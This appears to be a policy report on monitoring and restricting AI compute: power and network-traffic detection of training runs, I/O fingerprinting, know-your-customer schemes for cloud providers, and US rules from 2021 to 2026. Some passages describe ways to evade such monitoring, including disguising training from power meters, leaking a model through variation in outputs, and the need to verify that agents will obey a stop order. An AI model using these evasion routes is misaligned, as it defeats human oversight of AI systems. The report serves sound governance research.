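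In the simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, a meter that made a separate decision every five minutes would raise about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence over a day, which cut the rate to about one false alarm per thousand days. The best disguise they tried hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In a small experiment with real training, this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

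However, the meter detects a regular cycle, and work other than training can produce one. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of inference in large batches. If our ministry queued its claims during the day and summarised them all overnight, this ordinary job could look a little like training. Kimpson and colleagues also had to invent their own model of how inference draws power, and they have not yet checked it against a real data centre.

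### Reading the traffic between machines

The method closest to commercial practice uses network traffic. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has run since October 2024 on a production platform for training language models. The team, which includes Huawei Cloud staff, built it because the platform's engineers needed to find out why customers' training runs were slow without seeing the customers' private settings or knowing which machines belonged to which job.

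Network switches on the platform record the sender, recipient, time and size of each data transfer, but not its content. The program puts two chips in the same group whenever they exchange data. Chips in one training job communicate only with each other, so separate groups soon form. The switches don't record traffic between chips inside a single machine, so the program also merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of machines. From one minute of records, it found 19 jobs on 2,880 chips, and the platform's internal customers confirmed the result. On a job with 1,024 chips, it reconstructed the timing of each training step with an error below 0.3%.

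Encrypting the data would not prevent this, because the program uses only addresses, times and sizes. But Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the program could distinguish training from inference or from a physics simulation. They already knew that the platform's customers used it to train models, which the provider of a general-purpose cloud would have to establish separately.

An intelligence agency that tapped the cables leaving a data centre would miss most of what the provider could see. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the data centre's internal network, while only modest and irregular traffic crosses the outside connection. A regulator or a foreign state therefore needs the provider's cooperation, or equipment inside the building, to do this kind of monitoring.

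### Fingerprinting everything that goes in and out

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way for an inspector to check a data centre's traffic without first working out what each job is. The method is intended for international agreements in which the inspector doesn't trust the operator and the operator doesn't want to reveal its secrets.

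A gateway device sits on every connection between the AI cluster and the outside world. It rewrites unused parts of each data packet and evens out the timing, since the operator could hide messages in either. Then it computes a hash of the content, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does. Only the hashes go to the inspector. The operator can check this because an optical splitter gives it a copy of everything the inspector receives.

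The operator keeps the original traffic. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and asks for the matching originals, which a secure facility examines without showing them to the inspector. The facility can rerun the declared computation and check that the outputs match. If the operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

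Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in software but have not built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single data-centre link commonly carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. They argue that specialised hardware could keep up, since similar equipment already does part of the job at that speed.

A more basic difficulty is that model outputs vary slightly from run to run, and an operator could hide information in the variation. In the worst case considered, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The gateway also can't detect a secret job whose results never leave the building. Making the outputs exactly repeatable would largely prevent this leak, and monitoring inside the cluster would help detect secret jobs.

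The scheme would also be awkward for our ministry, because the operator has to store every request, including claimants' letters and medical notes, for as long as the rules require. A ministry that had chosen a service with no data retention would lose that protection.

### Why running a model is harder to monitor

A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks. The machines have to exchange results at every step, which produces a steady rhythm and a recognisable pattern of traffic. Inference is harder to recognise because it consists of small, independent requests. A 70-billion-parameter model can fit on a single machine, so there may be no traffic between machines to analyse, and an operator can spread copies of it across several regions or providers. Requests also join and leave the queue constantly, which makes any rhythm harder to detect.

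The volume of computation is also a poor guide to harm. Summarising a benefits claim and drafting a fraudulent letter to a claimant can take the same number of FLOP on the same chip, so a person or program has to read the text to tell them apart. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that this intrudes on users far more than checking on a training run. Identity checks are harder too, because a training cluster usually has one large, identifiable customer, while a model may answer millions of requests from other programs on behalf of people the provider doesn't know. The legal thresholds Ansari reviews don't help, since they count only training compute.

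The difficulty of monitoring AI workloads depends on what the customer rents. On a managed model service, the provider already handles the text and can run an abuse classifier over it. If the customer rents servers, the provider may see only that a few chips are busy during office hours, and it then has to rely on metadata and business records, as Microsoft did when it reviewed an Israeli military customer in 2025.

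Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that commercial providers already use the technology behind 15 of them. Most depend on the cooperation of the company running the model, and Ansari judged none of them adequate against a highly capable state that was running the model itself. A provider could therefore notice a caseworker who misused the summariser on a managed service, but would find it much harder to supervise a government determined to hide its activity on its own machines.

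### Slowing and stopping a workload

A provider can slow or stop a workload in several ways, some much more selective than others.

| Means | What it affects | How selective it is |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | How many chips or machines an account may use | Usually covers one type of machine in one region; all jobs that need it share the limit |
| Rate limit | Requests or tokens per minute on a managed model service | Can cover one model in one account |
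| Stopping a machine | Everything on that machine | Selective if the machine does only one job |
| Revoked credential | The access of one person or program | Selective if each program has its own credential |
| Suspended account | Everything in the account | Very broad |

A quota mainly prevents growth. If a provider froze the ministry's quota, the summariser would keep running on its existing machines, but the ministry could not add more when claims surged. Lowering a rate limit affects users sooner. If the provider halved the number of requests allowed per minute, caseworkers would soon wait longer for summaries or see error messages, although the service would technically still be available.

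A credential is the digital key a person or program uses to log in. Revoking the summariser's credential for a managed model would stop the summaries without affecting the payment system, provided the two didn't share a credential. On rented servers, revoking it might not stop the summaries, because a machine that already holds the model and the claims can keep running without logging in again. The provider would then have to stop the machine or cut its network connection.

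On rented servers, the hard part is identifying which machine to stop, since the provider may know that machine 14 is busy without knowing whether that machine summarises claims or pays them. The ministry could help by labelling its machines and giving each application a separate account, but this would also make its operations easier for the provider to map.

Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could limit a suspicious customer's computing while it investigates. This would harm an innocent customer less than a suspension would, but it could still hurt a ministry. If a classifier mistook the overnight claims batch for training and the provider halved the number of chips, thousands of summaries might be missing in the morning.

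An air-gapped cloud has the same kinds of controls, but in Google's version the ministry's administrators and the infrastructure operator hold them. Usage records also stay on site, so Google can't monitor the workload remotely.

If the provider's own employees operate the air-gapped cloud, as AWS's do for US intelligence agencies, they may still be able to see the metadata and stop a machine. But they have to do it from inside the system, and the system's owner can control who enters the building. An executive at headquarters, or a foreign government that had issued the company an order, would first have to get one of those employees to act.

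## Policy studies proposing know-your-customer checks for computing power

Since 2023, a small group of policy researchers, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research non-profit, has proposed that cloud companies run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone who rents enough computing power to train a leading AI model, much as banks check the people who open accounts. Cloud companies can calculate a customer's total computing use from billing records and can close the account, and the researchers want governments to make use of both abilities.

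### Why start with the provider

In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) give four reasons computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. Chips are physical goods, so a supplier can withhold them. Regulators can count them and measure their use. And very few companies design the chips, make them or run the data centres that house them.

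Cloud providers can serve as enforcement points only if large AI jobs need a great deal of computing power, few firms supply it, and those firms already keep useful records.

The first is true of training at the frontier. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 10,000 chips for about 290 days, or 100,000 chips for a month. But a model can be dangerous without being large. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Its training took fewer than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. A threshold low enough to catch dangerous models of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

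The second is roughly true, since three companies dominate the cloud market and few others could host a frontier training run. But some of the largest AI developers, including Google and Meta, own their data centres, so they can use the chips without going through a separate company.

The third is the most secure, at least for one provider at a time. However, as Ansari points out, nobody adds up what one customer uses across several clouds, and the records don't cover machines the customer owns.

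### Egan and Heim's scheme

In 2023 American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. The United States had restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still use them over the internet. A bill in Congress would have banned this. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, preferred customer checks because they thought a ban would lose American firms business and push China to build its own supply. Renting also had an advantage over exporting, in their view, because a provider knows how much computing power a customer has used and can end access at any time, while a government can't recall an exported chip.

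Their scheme sets a threshold in total FLOP. They suggested the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models, so that the checks would at first affect only a handful of projects. The government would review the threshold regularly with the industry, and might lower it if algorithms became more efficient or raise it if defences against misuse improved.

The provider counts each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a customer running 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation would trigger the first warning after about 14 days and the second after 23, and would reach the threshold after 29. If it had not passed the checks by then, the provider would cut it off. The benefits ministry would stay far below the threshold. Egan and Heim expect few customers to reach the threshold unexpectedly, because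 anyone who needs thousands of chips usually has to order them in advance and negotiate with a sales team.

Once a customer qualifies, the provider would identify the company, its key personnel and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over it or owns at least 25%. It would collect proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and lists of directors and board members. For the individuals, it would record names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and official identity numbers, and check these details against government registries. The customer would also state in general terms how it plans to use the computing power and give details of anyone it sublets to.

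The provider then watches for use that doesn't fit the customer's stated purpose, such as activity that looks like training when the customer said it would only run a model. The provider doesn't read the customer's code or data, so Egan and Heim concede that the stated purpose is hard to verify.

The provider would keep most customers' details and report to the government only the customers who match a "high-risk" profile written by officials. The profile could cover companies on US sanctions lists, as well as customers with strong links to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more computing power than the leading models use.

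The power to refuse service comes from separate rules, which the checks help enforce. Egan and Heim recommended requiring providers to get a licence before supplying above-threshold computing power to anyone on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of organisations subject to export restrictions. The government could also order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the scheme's rules, and could later make access depend on safety and cybersecurity practices. A new unit in the Commerce Department would administer these measures. Providers that ignored their duties would face fines, and employees who reported them might receive rewards.

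*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" to prevent training above an agreed limit. It would combine KYC checks with chip registries and limits built into the hardware. This goes further than Egan and Heim's scheme, which would mostly help a government learn who is training large models.

### Microsoft's proposal

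Microsoft called for KYC-style rules in its May 2023 report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. In an interview with Technology Record (2023), the company described an approach it calls KY3C, which "imposes certain obligations to know one's cloud, customers and content". Microsoft took the idea from financial rules that require banks to verify identities, draw up risk profiles and monitor transactions.

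In the blueprint, Microsoft also proposed that AI systems controlling critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water systems and emergency services, run only in licensed data centres. To get a licence, the data centre's operator would have to build in a second way to intervene if the application's safety controls failed. Microsoft compares this to the brake that stops a lift when its cable snaps.

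Microsoft's proposal would apply based on what a model controls, rather than how much computing power it uses, as in Egan and Heim's scheme. A small model that controls a city's water supply would need licensed infrastructure, while a huge model that writes advertisements would not. Microsoft would benefit from such a rule because it has the data centres and compliance staff to qualify early, although it said that licensees need not be hyperscalers and that infrastructure operators could build and license their own facilities. But if a public water authority rents its infrastructure, the rule would give another party the means to stop its system.

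### Four roles for a provider

Identity checks are only part of what a provider could do. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues, including Egan, describe four roles.

As a *securer*, the provider protects models and data from theft, for example by guarding the building and isolating customers' machines from one another. Heim and colleagues judge current defences adequate against opportunistic attackers if customers handle their share of the security, but not against persistent, well-resourced experts. They suggest the law could set a minimum standard, as it already does for data centres that hold American health records.

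As a *record keeper*, a cloud provider stores information about who used which machines. If an AI system later caused financial loss or injury, investigators could use the records to trace who had developed and run it. The provider doesn't need to analyse anything in the meantime and might hand over detailed records only in response to a warrant.

A provider acting as a *verifier* does have to examine how customers use its computing power. If a developer says it used its computing on several small models and so had no duty to report a large one, the provider could compare that statement with the pattern of use and refer a mismatch to the regulator. Before releasing the chips for a large training run, the provider could also ask for proof that the developer had notified the government.

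An *enforcer* limits or refuses service, for instance to a developer without a required licence. Heim and colleagues want to keep this role separate from verification. The police, rather than the provider, may give a government grounds to stop a customer, and a violation the provider finds may call for a fine instead of a shutdown. They also want customers to be able to appeal.

That separation matters because a provider with all four roles would gather the evidence, judge it and enforce its own decision. The proposal leaves the rules to government, but the provider's staff would still decide which mismatches look suspicious.

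The four roles apply mainly to rented hardware. Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer a ready-made model, though they say the same roles could help if governments chose to regulate those services. A ministry that sends its claims to Amazon Bedrock falls outside the proposal both because it uses a ready-made model and because it uses so little computing.

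### How far the comparison with banks holds

American banks must identify their customers and the people who own or control them, assess the risk each customer poses, examine the riskier ones more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. A Treasury agency, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, enforces these duties. Egan and Heim took their list of checks largely from this system and also drew lessons from its failures.

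Between 1972 and 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but so did evasion. Because banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, customers began splitting their money across days and accounts. This practice, known as structuring, is now a crime in itself.

In some ways a cloud scheme would be easier to run than a banking one. There are far fewer large cloud providers than banks, and far fewer frontier developers than account holders. Splitting a training run between data centres also slows it down, whereas cash is easy to split.

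The comparison with banking fails in other respects. A bank sees both ends of a payment, but a cloud provider may see only that some chips were busy, and researchers are still studying how accurately it can infer the rest. Banks have some idea of what to look for because money laundering is a crime, whereas training a large model is usually legal, so regulators would have to define what makes it suspicious. A bank can also freeze money that is still in an account, but closing a developer's cloud account won't recover a finished model that the developer has already copied to other machines.

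Banks also follow international standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets these standards and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. Computing has no such body. Heim and colleagues suggest creating one, but warn that some governments might choose loose rules to attract data centres, as Ireland used low corporate taxes to attract multinationals.

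### Objections and replies

Know-your-customer checks give more people access to sensitive commercial and personal information, which increases the risk of leaks. Supporters usually reply that the schemes concern a few large companies and rely on records that providers already hold. European privacy law also protects individuals much more than companies.

This reply works better within one country than across borders. Heim and colleagues note that the European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and they expect similar trouble if American providers must report on foreign customers. They propose that providers report instead to the customer's own government, if it is an ally. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, are more doubtful in *Position*. They cite a finding by the Information Technology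 and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that KYC for cloud providers is incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy. Google has a stake in the answer because it is a provider that would have to run the checks.

One objection to these checks is cost, since financial institutions spent an estimated $274 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, about $41 billion of it in the United States. Egan and Heim reply that their threshold would affect only customers with contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, whom providers already vet for ability to pay. That is convincing as long as the threshold stays high, but if a government extended the checks to every customer, providers' costs would be much closer to those of banks.

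Even a modest cost would burden small providers more than Amazon. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that new duties could keep smaller firms out of the market and further concentrate power among the hyperscalers, which would leave governments with fewer alternatives when they buy cloud services.

Avellar and Grunewald report that the White House has requested $450 million in 2027 funding for the bureau that enforces American export controls, and that even this would not fully close the bureau's resource gap. They suggest that accredited private auditors check whether chip exporters have properly carried out their know-your-customer checks, though no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

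A developer could split a job among several providers and stay below the threshold at each. Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above today's largest models, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide the next one, and few companies have that much capacity to rent out.

Dividing a run among providers to stay below the threshold is hard only when the run is far above it. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer could divide a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP between two providers and stay below the threshold at each. To catch this, the providers would have to compare customer lists, which could breach American competition law. Egan and Heim suggest that the government issue guidance on what the law allows, and that providers use private set intersection, a cryptographic method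 that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. The method would miss a developer that used a different shell company at each provider. Ownership checks are supposed to expose such companies, but Avellar and Grunewald note that the quality of automated screening is limited by the quality of its data.

As algorithms improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with less computing, so a fixed compute threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to cover. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield answer that the most capable models will still come from a few companies with enormous resources, as long as more computing keeps producing better models. Watching those companies makes sense if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else. But if it comes from reaching a fixed level of skill, say in designing a pathogen, other developers will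 eventually reach that level while staying below the threshold.

A developer can also use less computing power to train a model and more to run it. Goemans and colleagues describe a technique that let a four-billion-parameter model match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by doing more computation on each question. Ansari estimates that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might require only 10^24 in another that uses more computation when it runs. Egan and Heim leave out the computing power used to run models, so their scheme would not detect this shift.

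Open-weight models are even harder to cover, because anyone with suitable hardware can run one without a cloud account. Ansari concludes that rules applied only through the hyperscalers would leave this use ungoverned. Supporters of KYC don't really dispute this, and present the checks as one safeguard among several, aimed at the largest projects.

Some cloud providers compete with their own customers. Google sells its Gemini models and also rents computing power to Anthropic, a rival developer. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has close financial ties to OpenAI. Such a provider might overlook a violation by its own AI team or a partner, because both profit from rapid progress. It might also be especially strict with a rival, or learn something about the rival's plans from the know-your-customer file.

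Heim and colleagues deal mainly with the first temptation. They warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" and propose outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and perhaps licences for the providers themselves. They also suggest using competition law to limit the closest partnerships. Their broader call for independence between providers and customers also applies to the second temptation, but a rule separating KYC staff from a provider's AI and sales teams would address it more directly. Without such safeguards, companies with a financial interest in the result would do much of the checking.

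### When the customer is the government

The proposals mostly assume that the customer is a company and that the state is the regulator. Heim and colleagues mention government agencies among the providers' customers, but then focus on large corporations. Egan and Heim propose checking a customer's proof of incorporation and identifying anyone who owns at least 25% of it, but a ministry is not incorporated and has no such owners. They do not discuss the home state's own agencies as customers.

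Neither scheme exempts public bodies. Under a literal reading of Egan and Heim's text, the US Defense Department would be an "entity" above the threshold if it rented enough computing power to train a frontier model. The provider would then have to decide whether to report one government department to another. Egan and Heim also want the Commerce Department's new unit to work closely with the Defense Department, which would therefore have helped to shape the checks applied to it.

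| Proposal | Main target | Government customers |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Anyone renting above-threshold computing from US providers | Foreign bodies may match a high-risk profile; silent on the home state's |
| Microsoft | AI in critical infrastructure; suppliers of AI to US agencies | Covered, mainly through purchasing rules |
| Heim and colleagues | Companies developing or running frontier AI | Mentioned, then left aside |
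| Avellar and Grunewald | Foreign buyers of US chips | Foreign militaries covered; domestic use is not an export |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | All training above a global limit | Presumably covered, since the models are arms-control treaties |

Microsoft's blueprint comes closest to covering our ministry. It proposed that US agencies buy AI for "critical decision systems" only from suppliers that declare they follow a risk-management framework published by NIST. The term covers systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights or their access to important services, so a tool that summarises benefit claims might well qualify. Microsoft also suggested that agencies follow the framework when developing their own AI. But the proposal relies on suppliers to attest to their own compliance, and the government would be setting rules for its own purchases.

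Foreign governments would face more scrutiny than the provider's own. If a British ministry trained a very large model on an American cloud, US officials could require the provider to identify the ministry and, if it matched a high-risk profile, report it. The provider might never have to identify or report a US agency doing the same work. Under Heim and colleagues' plan for allies, the report on the ministry would go to the British government instead.

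A FLOP threshold is also a poor way to find the government projects that might matter most. Goemans and colleagues point out that states can combine an ordinary model with classified data, secret expertise or military hardware. They cite research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training computing would have. A state with such data could stay far below the threshold. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of civilian control over military AI, gives running models the same weight as developing them. It also points out that when AI agents operate the control plane, someone has to verify that the agents running a workload will obey an order to stop it.

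Even if a provider noticed a government department doing something wrong, it would have reasons to keep quiet. The government writes the rules the provider must follow and may be one of its largest customers. A provider that reported or suspended the department would risk losing future orders, and it would need a legal basis for stopping a public service. The report would also go to an agency that answers to the same government.

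Heim, Anderljung and Belfield recognise that governments could abuse control over computing. They recommend judicial review, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors general, public reports and limits on what regulators may ask for. These safeguards restrain the state when it regulates other people's computing. Applying them to the government's own computing would mean sending records of its large workloads to a body outside the department that runs them, such as a national audit office or a parliamentary committee with security clearance.

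Better identity checks would add little for most ministries, because the provider already knows who they are. Under the monitoring that Goemans and colleagues consider, verification could even reduce scrutiny, because a provider would not inspect unusual activity that fitted a verified user's legitimate purpose. A claimant who suspects that the benefits ministry's summaries leave out medical evidence needs someone with the authority to examine the system.

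## The record of customer-identification rules from 2021 to 2026

American officials began work on identity checks for cloud customers before researchers linked the idea to AI. The officials were first concerned about hackers who rented servers, and later also about the training of AI models. The most ambitious version of the checks never became law. The rule that did take effect, in November 2026, is an export control, although the Commerce Department had held for years that renting out a computer was not an export.

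### Why renting was not exporting

American export controls restrict which goods, software and technical information can leave the country. In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, whether the rules covered cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that they did not, because a provider that rents out computing power sends the customer no goods, software or technical information. The provider therefore makes no export and does not have to ask the customer's nationality.

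A provider still needed a licence to send a customer controlled software or manuals, or to provide a service that it knew would directly help certain countries build missiles, or anyone build chemical or biological weapons. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the requirement by ignoring warning signs. But the company had told BIS that cloud providers couldn't see which applications their customers ran, and a provider in that position would seldom know enough to need a licence for its services. BIS also warned that Treasury sanctions might require a separate licence.

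BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applies the same reasoning to software that customers use on a provider's server without downloading it. The foreign user sends data to the server and gets results back, while the software stays where it is. BIS applied this to foreign governments too. Companies need a licence to export some encryption products to government buyers in many countries, but those governments could use the same products on an American server without a licence.

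These letters mattered to few people outside the industry until October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In November 2023, BIS closed one gap by requiring a licence to supply such chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this requirement. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore couldn't buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent identical ones from a local data centre.

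### The 2021 order on foreign cloud customers

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed an executive order to address foreign hackers' use of American servers. The hackers were renting servers, attacking from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain the records. Some rented through foreign resellers, which made them even harder to trace. The order, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify their foreign customers' identities.

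Under the order, a provider would keep records that include the customer's name, address, national identification number, email address and telephone number, and the source of payment down to the card number or cryptocurrency wallet. The provider would also log the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the account, with the date and time of each visit. Providers already hold much of this information for billing, but the order would have required them to keep and check it.

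The order does not mention AI. Its definition of IaaS covers any service on which customers can run software they choose, including free trials and whole machines rented to one customer. A managed model service seems to fall outside that definition.

The order also provides for two ways the Commerce Secretary could bar customers or put conditions on their accounts. The Secretary could act against a particular foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for attacks or supplying them to attackers, or against a whole country if a significant number of people there did either. The second power could reach every customer in the country, presumably including government ministries, since the order's definition of a "person" extends to any organisation. Before using either power, the Secretary would have to consider the harm to legitimate business and the cost to American providers.

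American agencies would have noticed little, because they are not foreign persons. The order also leaves authorised military, intelligence and police work alone.

### The 2023 AI order and the 2024 proposal

Commerce missed the 180-day deadline by about two and a half years. It asked for public comments in September 2021 and received 21, but it still had not proposed a rule when President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023. That order also directed the department to require providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

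Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, a model counted as large under the AI order if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes 100,000 chips like those in the earlier examples, all in one data centre.

On 29 January 2024 the department published one proposed rule for both orders, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required every American IaaS provider to write a customer identification programme suited to its size and risks. The provider would establish whether each new customer was foreign and, if so, verify the identity of the customer and its beneficial owners, using the same 25% ownership test as Egan and Heim. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or fell out of use, and certify its programme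 to Commerce each year. The programme would also state when to refuse or close an account that the provider couldn't verify.

Only foreign customers needed verification, but a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking everyone. A benefits agency in Ohio, for example, would at least have had to answer whether it was foreign.

The proposed duties on resellers would have reached further into other governments' affairs. BIS defined a foreign reseller as any foreign person that opens an account with an American provider to provide the service to others. American providers would have had to make sure that these resellers verified their own foreign customers. "Foreign" here means foreign to the United States, so a British reseller would have had to check the identity of a British council that used its service. If a reseller failed to run a proper identification programme, the provider would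 have had 30 days to end the relationship.

The proposal did not cover foreign subsidiaries of American providers, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024), a law firm's summary. The same council might therefore have avoided the check by buying from an American provider's European subsidiary, unless Commerce treated the subsidiary as a reseller of its parent's services.

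Separately from the identity checks, a provider that knew of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model would have had 15 days to report it to Commerce. The provider would have had to give the customer's name, the estimated amount of computing, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the security precautions. Resellers would have reported to the provider, which would have passed the information to Commerce. The duty would have applied only to transactions the provider knew about, and a provider that rents out servers may not know what its customers are training.

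The proposal kept the powers to bar customers and required the department to investigate before making any finding. Because the 2021 order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, violators of the rule would have faced that law's penalties. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted upwards for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a wilful violation, a court can impose a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. The rule would have applied in addition to existing export controls and sanctions, as Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) points out.

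A provider could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that it followed good security practices against abuse. Some early commenters opposed any exemptions because they thought exemptions would defeat the order's purpose.

### Objections from the industry

According to the 2021 comments that BIS summarised in its proposal, providers collected no standard set of information from new customers, though most required an email address and a way to pay. Many commenters accepted record-keeping in principle. Most also warned of the cost, and several asked for freedom to decide which customers to examine more closely. Others expected foreign customers to move to providers outside the United States if Commerce could bar them at will.

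The checks seem likely to fail against skilled hackers, as some predicted, because a criminal who needs one cheap server for a week can use a stolen card and someone else's passport. A company that needs 100,000 chips for months would find it much harder to keep up a false name. The proposal put both under one rule, so its heaviest costs fell on millions of small accounts, where it was likely to achieve least.

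The trade association for internet infrastructure companies, i2Coalition (2024), told Commerce that it had "grave concerns" and that the proposal had several fatal flaws. It predicted harm to a wide range of internet companies, to users around the world who value their personal and commercial privacy, and eventually to American security. The association was not neutral, since its members would have paid for the checks, but its privacy argument still deserves weight. Customers' identity records could leak, and an identity rule ends anonymous hosting for dissidents as well as hackers.

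European privacy law posed another problem. Commerce said the rule would be consistent with international obligations, either because the law did not protect the information in question or because an exemption applied. That answer, which never came before a court, would have mattered most to the foreign public bodies whose details American providers would have held.

### Where the proposal stands

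The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and the Biden administration ended without issuing a final rule. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, including its instruction to require reports on AI training. Trump's own 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could still finalize the identity-check requirements.

It does not appear to have done so. In early 2026 the trade lawyer Scott Wise still described customer verification as something a new Act would make necessary (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The November 2026 rule amends the export regulations, not the part of the federal code that the 2024 proposal would have changed.

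Because of this delay, the Secretary still cannot make providers cut customers off under section 2 of the 2021 order, nearly six years after it was issued. That power becomes available only 180 days after the identity rules are final. The US government can still use sanctions to stop a provider from serving a foreign customer, as the Treasury did with Russia, but it has to rely on other law.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

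In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried a different method. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips and restricted exports of the unpublished parameters of some of the most capable closed models.

The rule addressed cloud rental through certifications by chip buyers. For certain shipments, a buyer in an allied country such as Germany or Japan would have had to certify that it would not transfer the chips to countries outside a list of allies. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, the certification also covered renting out access to the chips over the internet. For the largest shipments, BIS would have received the certification before the chips shipped.

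Under this rule, the threshold for a large shipment was 253,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of a chip's computing power in American export controls. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, as does one that performs 2,000 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers.

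The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and allied governments protested. BIS did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026, and in the meantime exporters had to work out which parts of the older guidance still applied.

### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet as well as exports of the chips. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), BIS had spent about 15 years trying to explain how export rules applied to the cloud, and newer chip controls had drawn attention to what many saw as a gap in its powers.

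The Act mainly grants authority. Customer checks would follow because a provider would need to know who its customer was to tell whether it needed a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud rental a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips, and expects the Act to require more customer checks. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* is less enthusiastic. It accepts that the bill would probably hinder adversaries' military and AI work, but warns that it would also limit AI development in the United States.

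Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored the Senate's version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill still seems to need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. When BIS acted in November, it relied on a 2018 export-control law instead.

Three days after the House vote, BIS (2026) relaxed its policy on selling chips to China. It stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 and began to consider applications case by case. The conditions for these sales include customer checks and lists of remote users. As a result, the cloud customers of Chinese chip buyers became subject to an American identity requirement before most customers of American clouds did.

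### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The department's announcement (BIS, 2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

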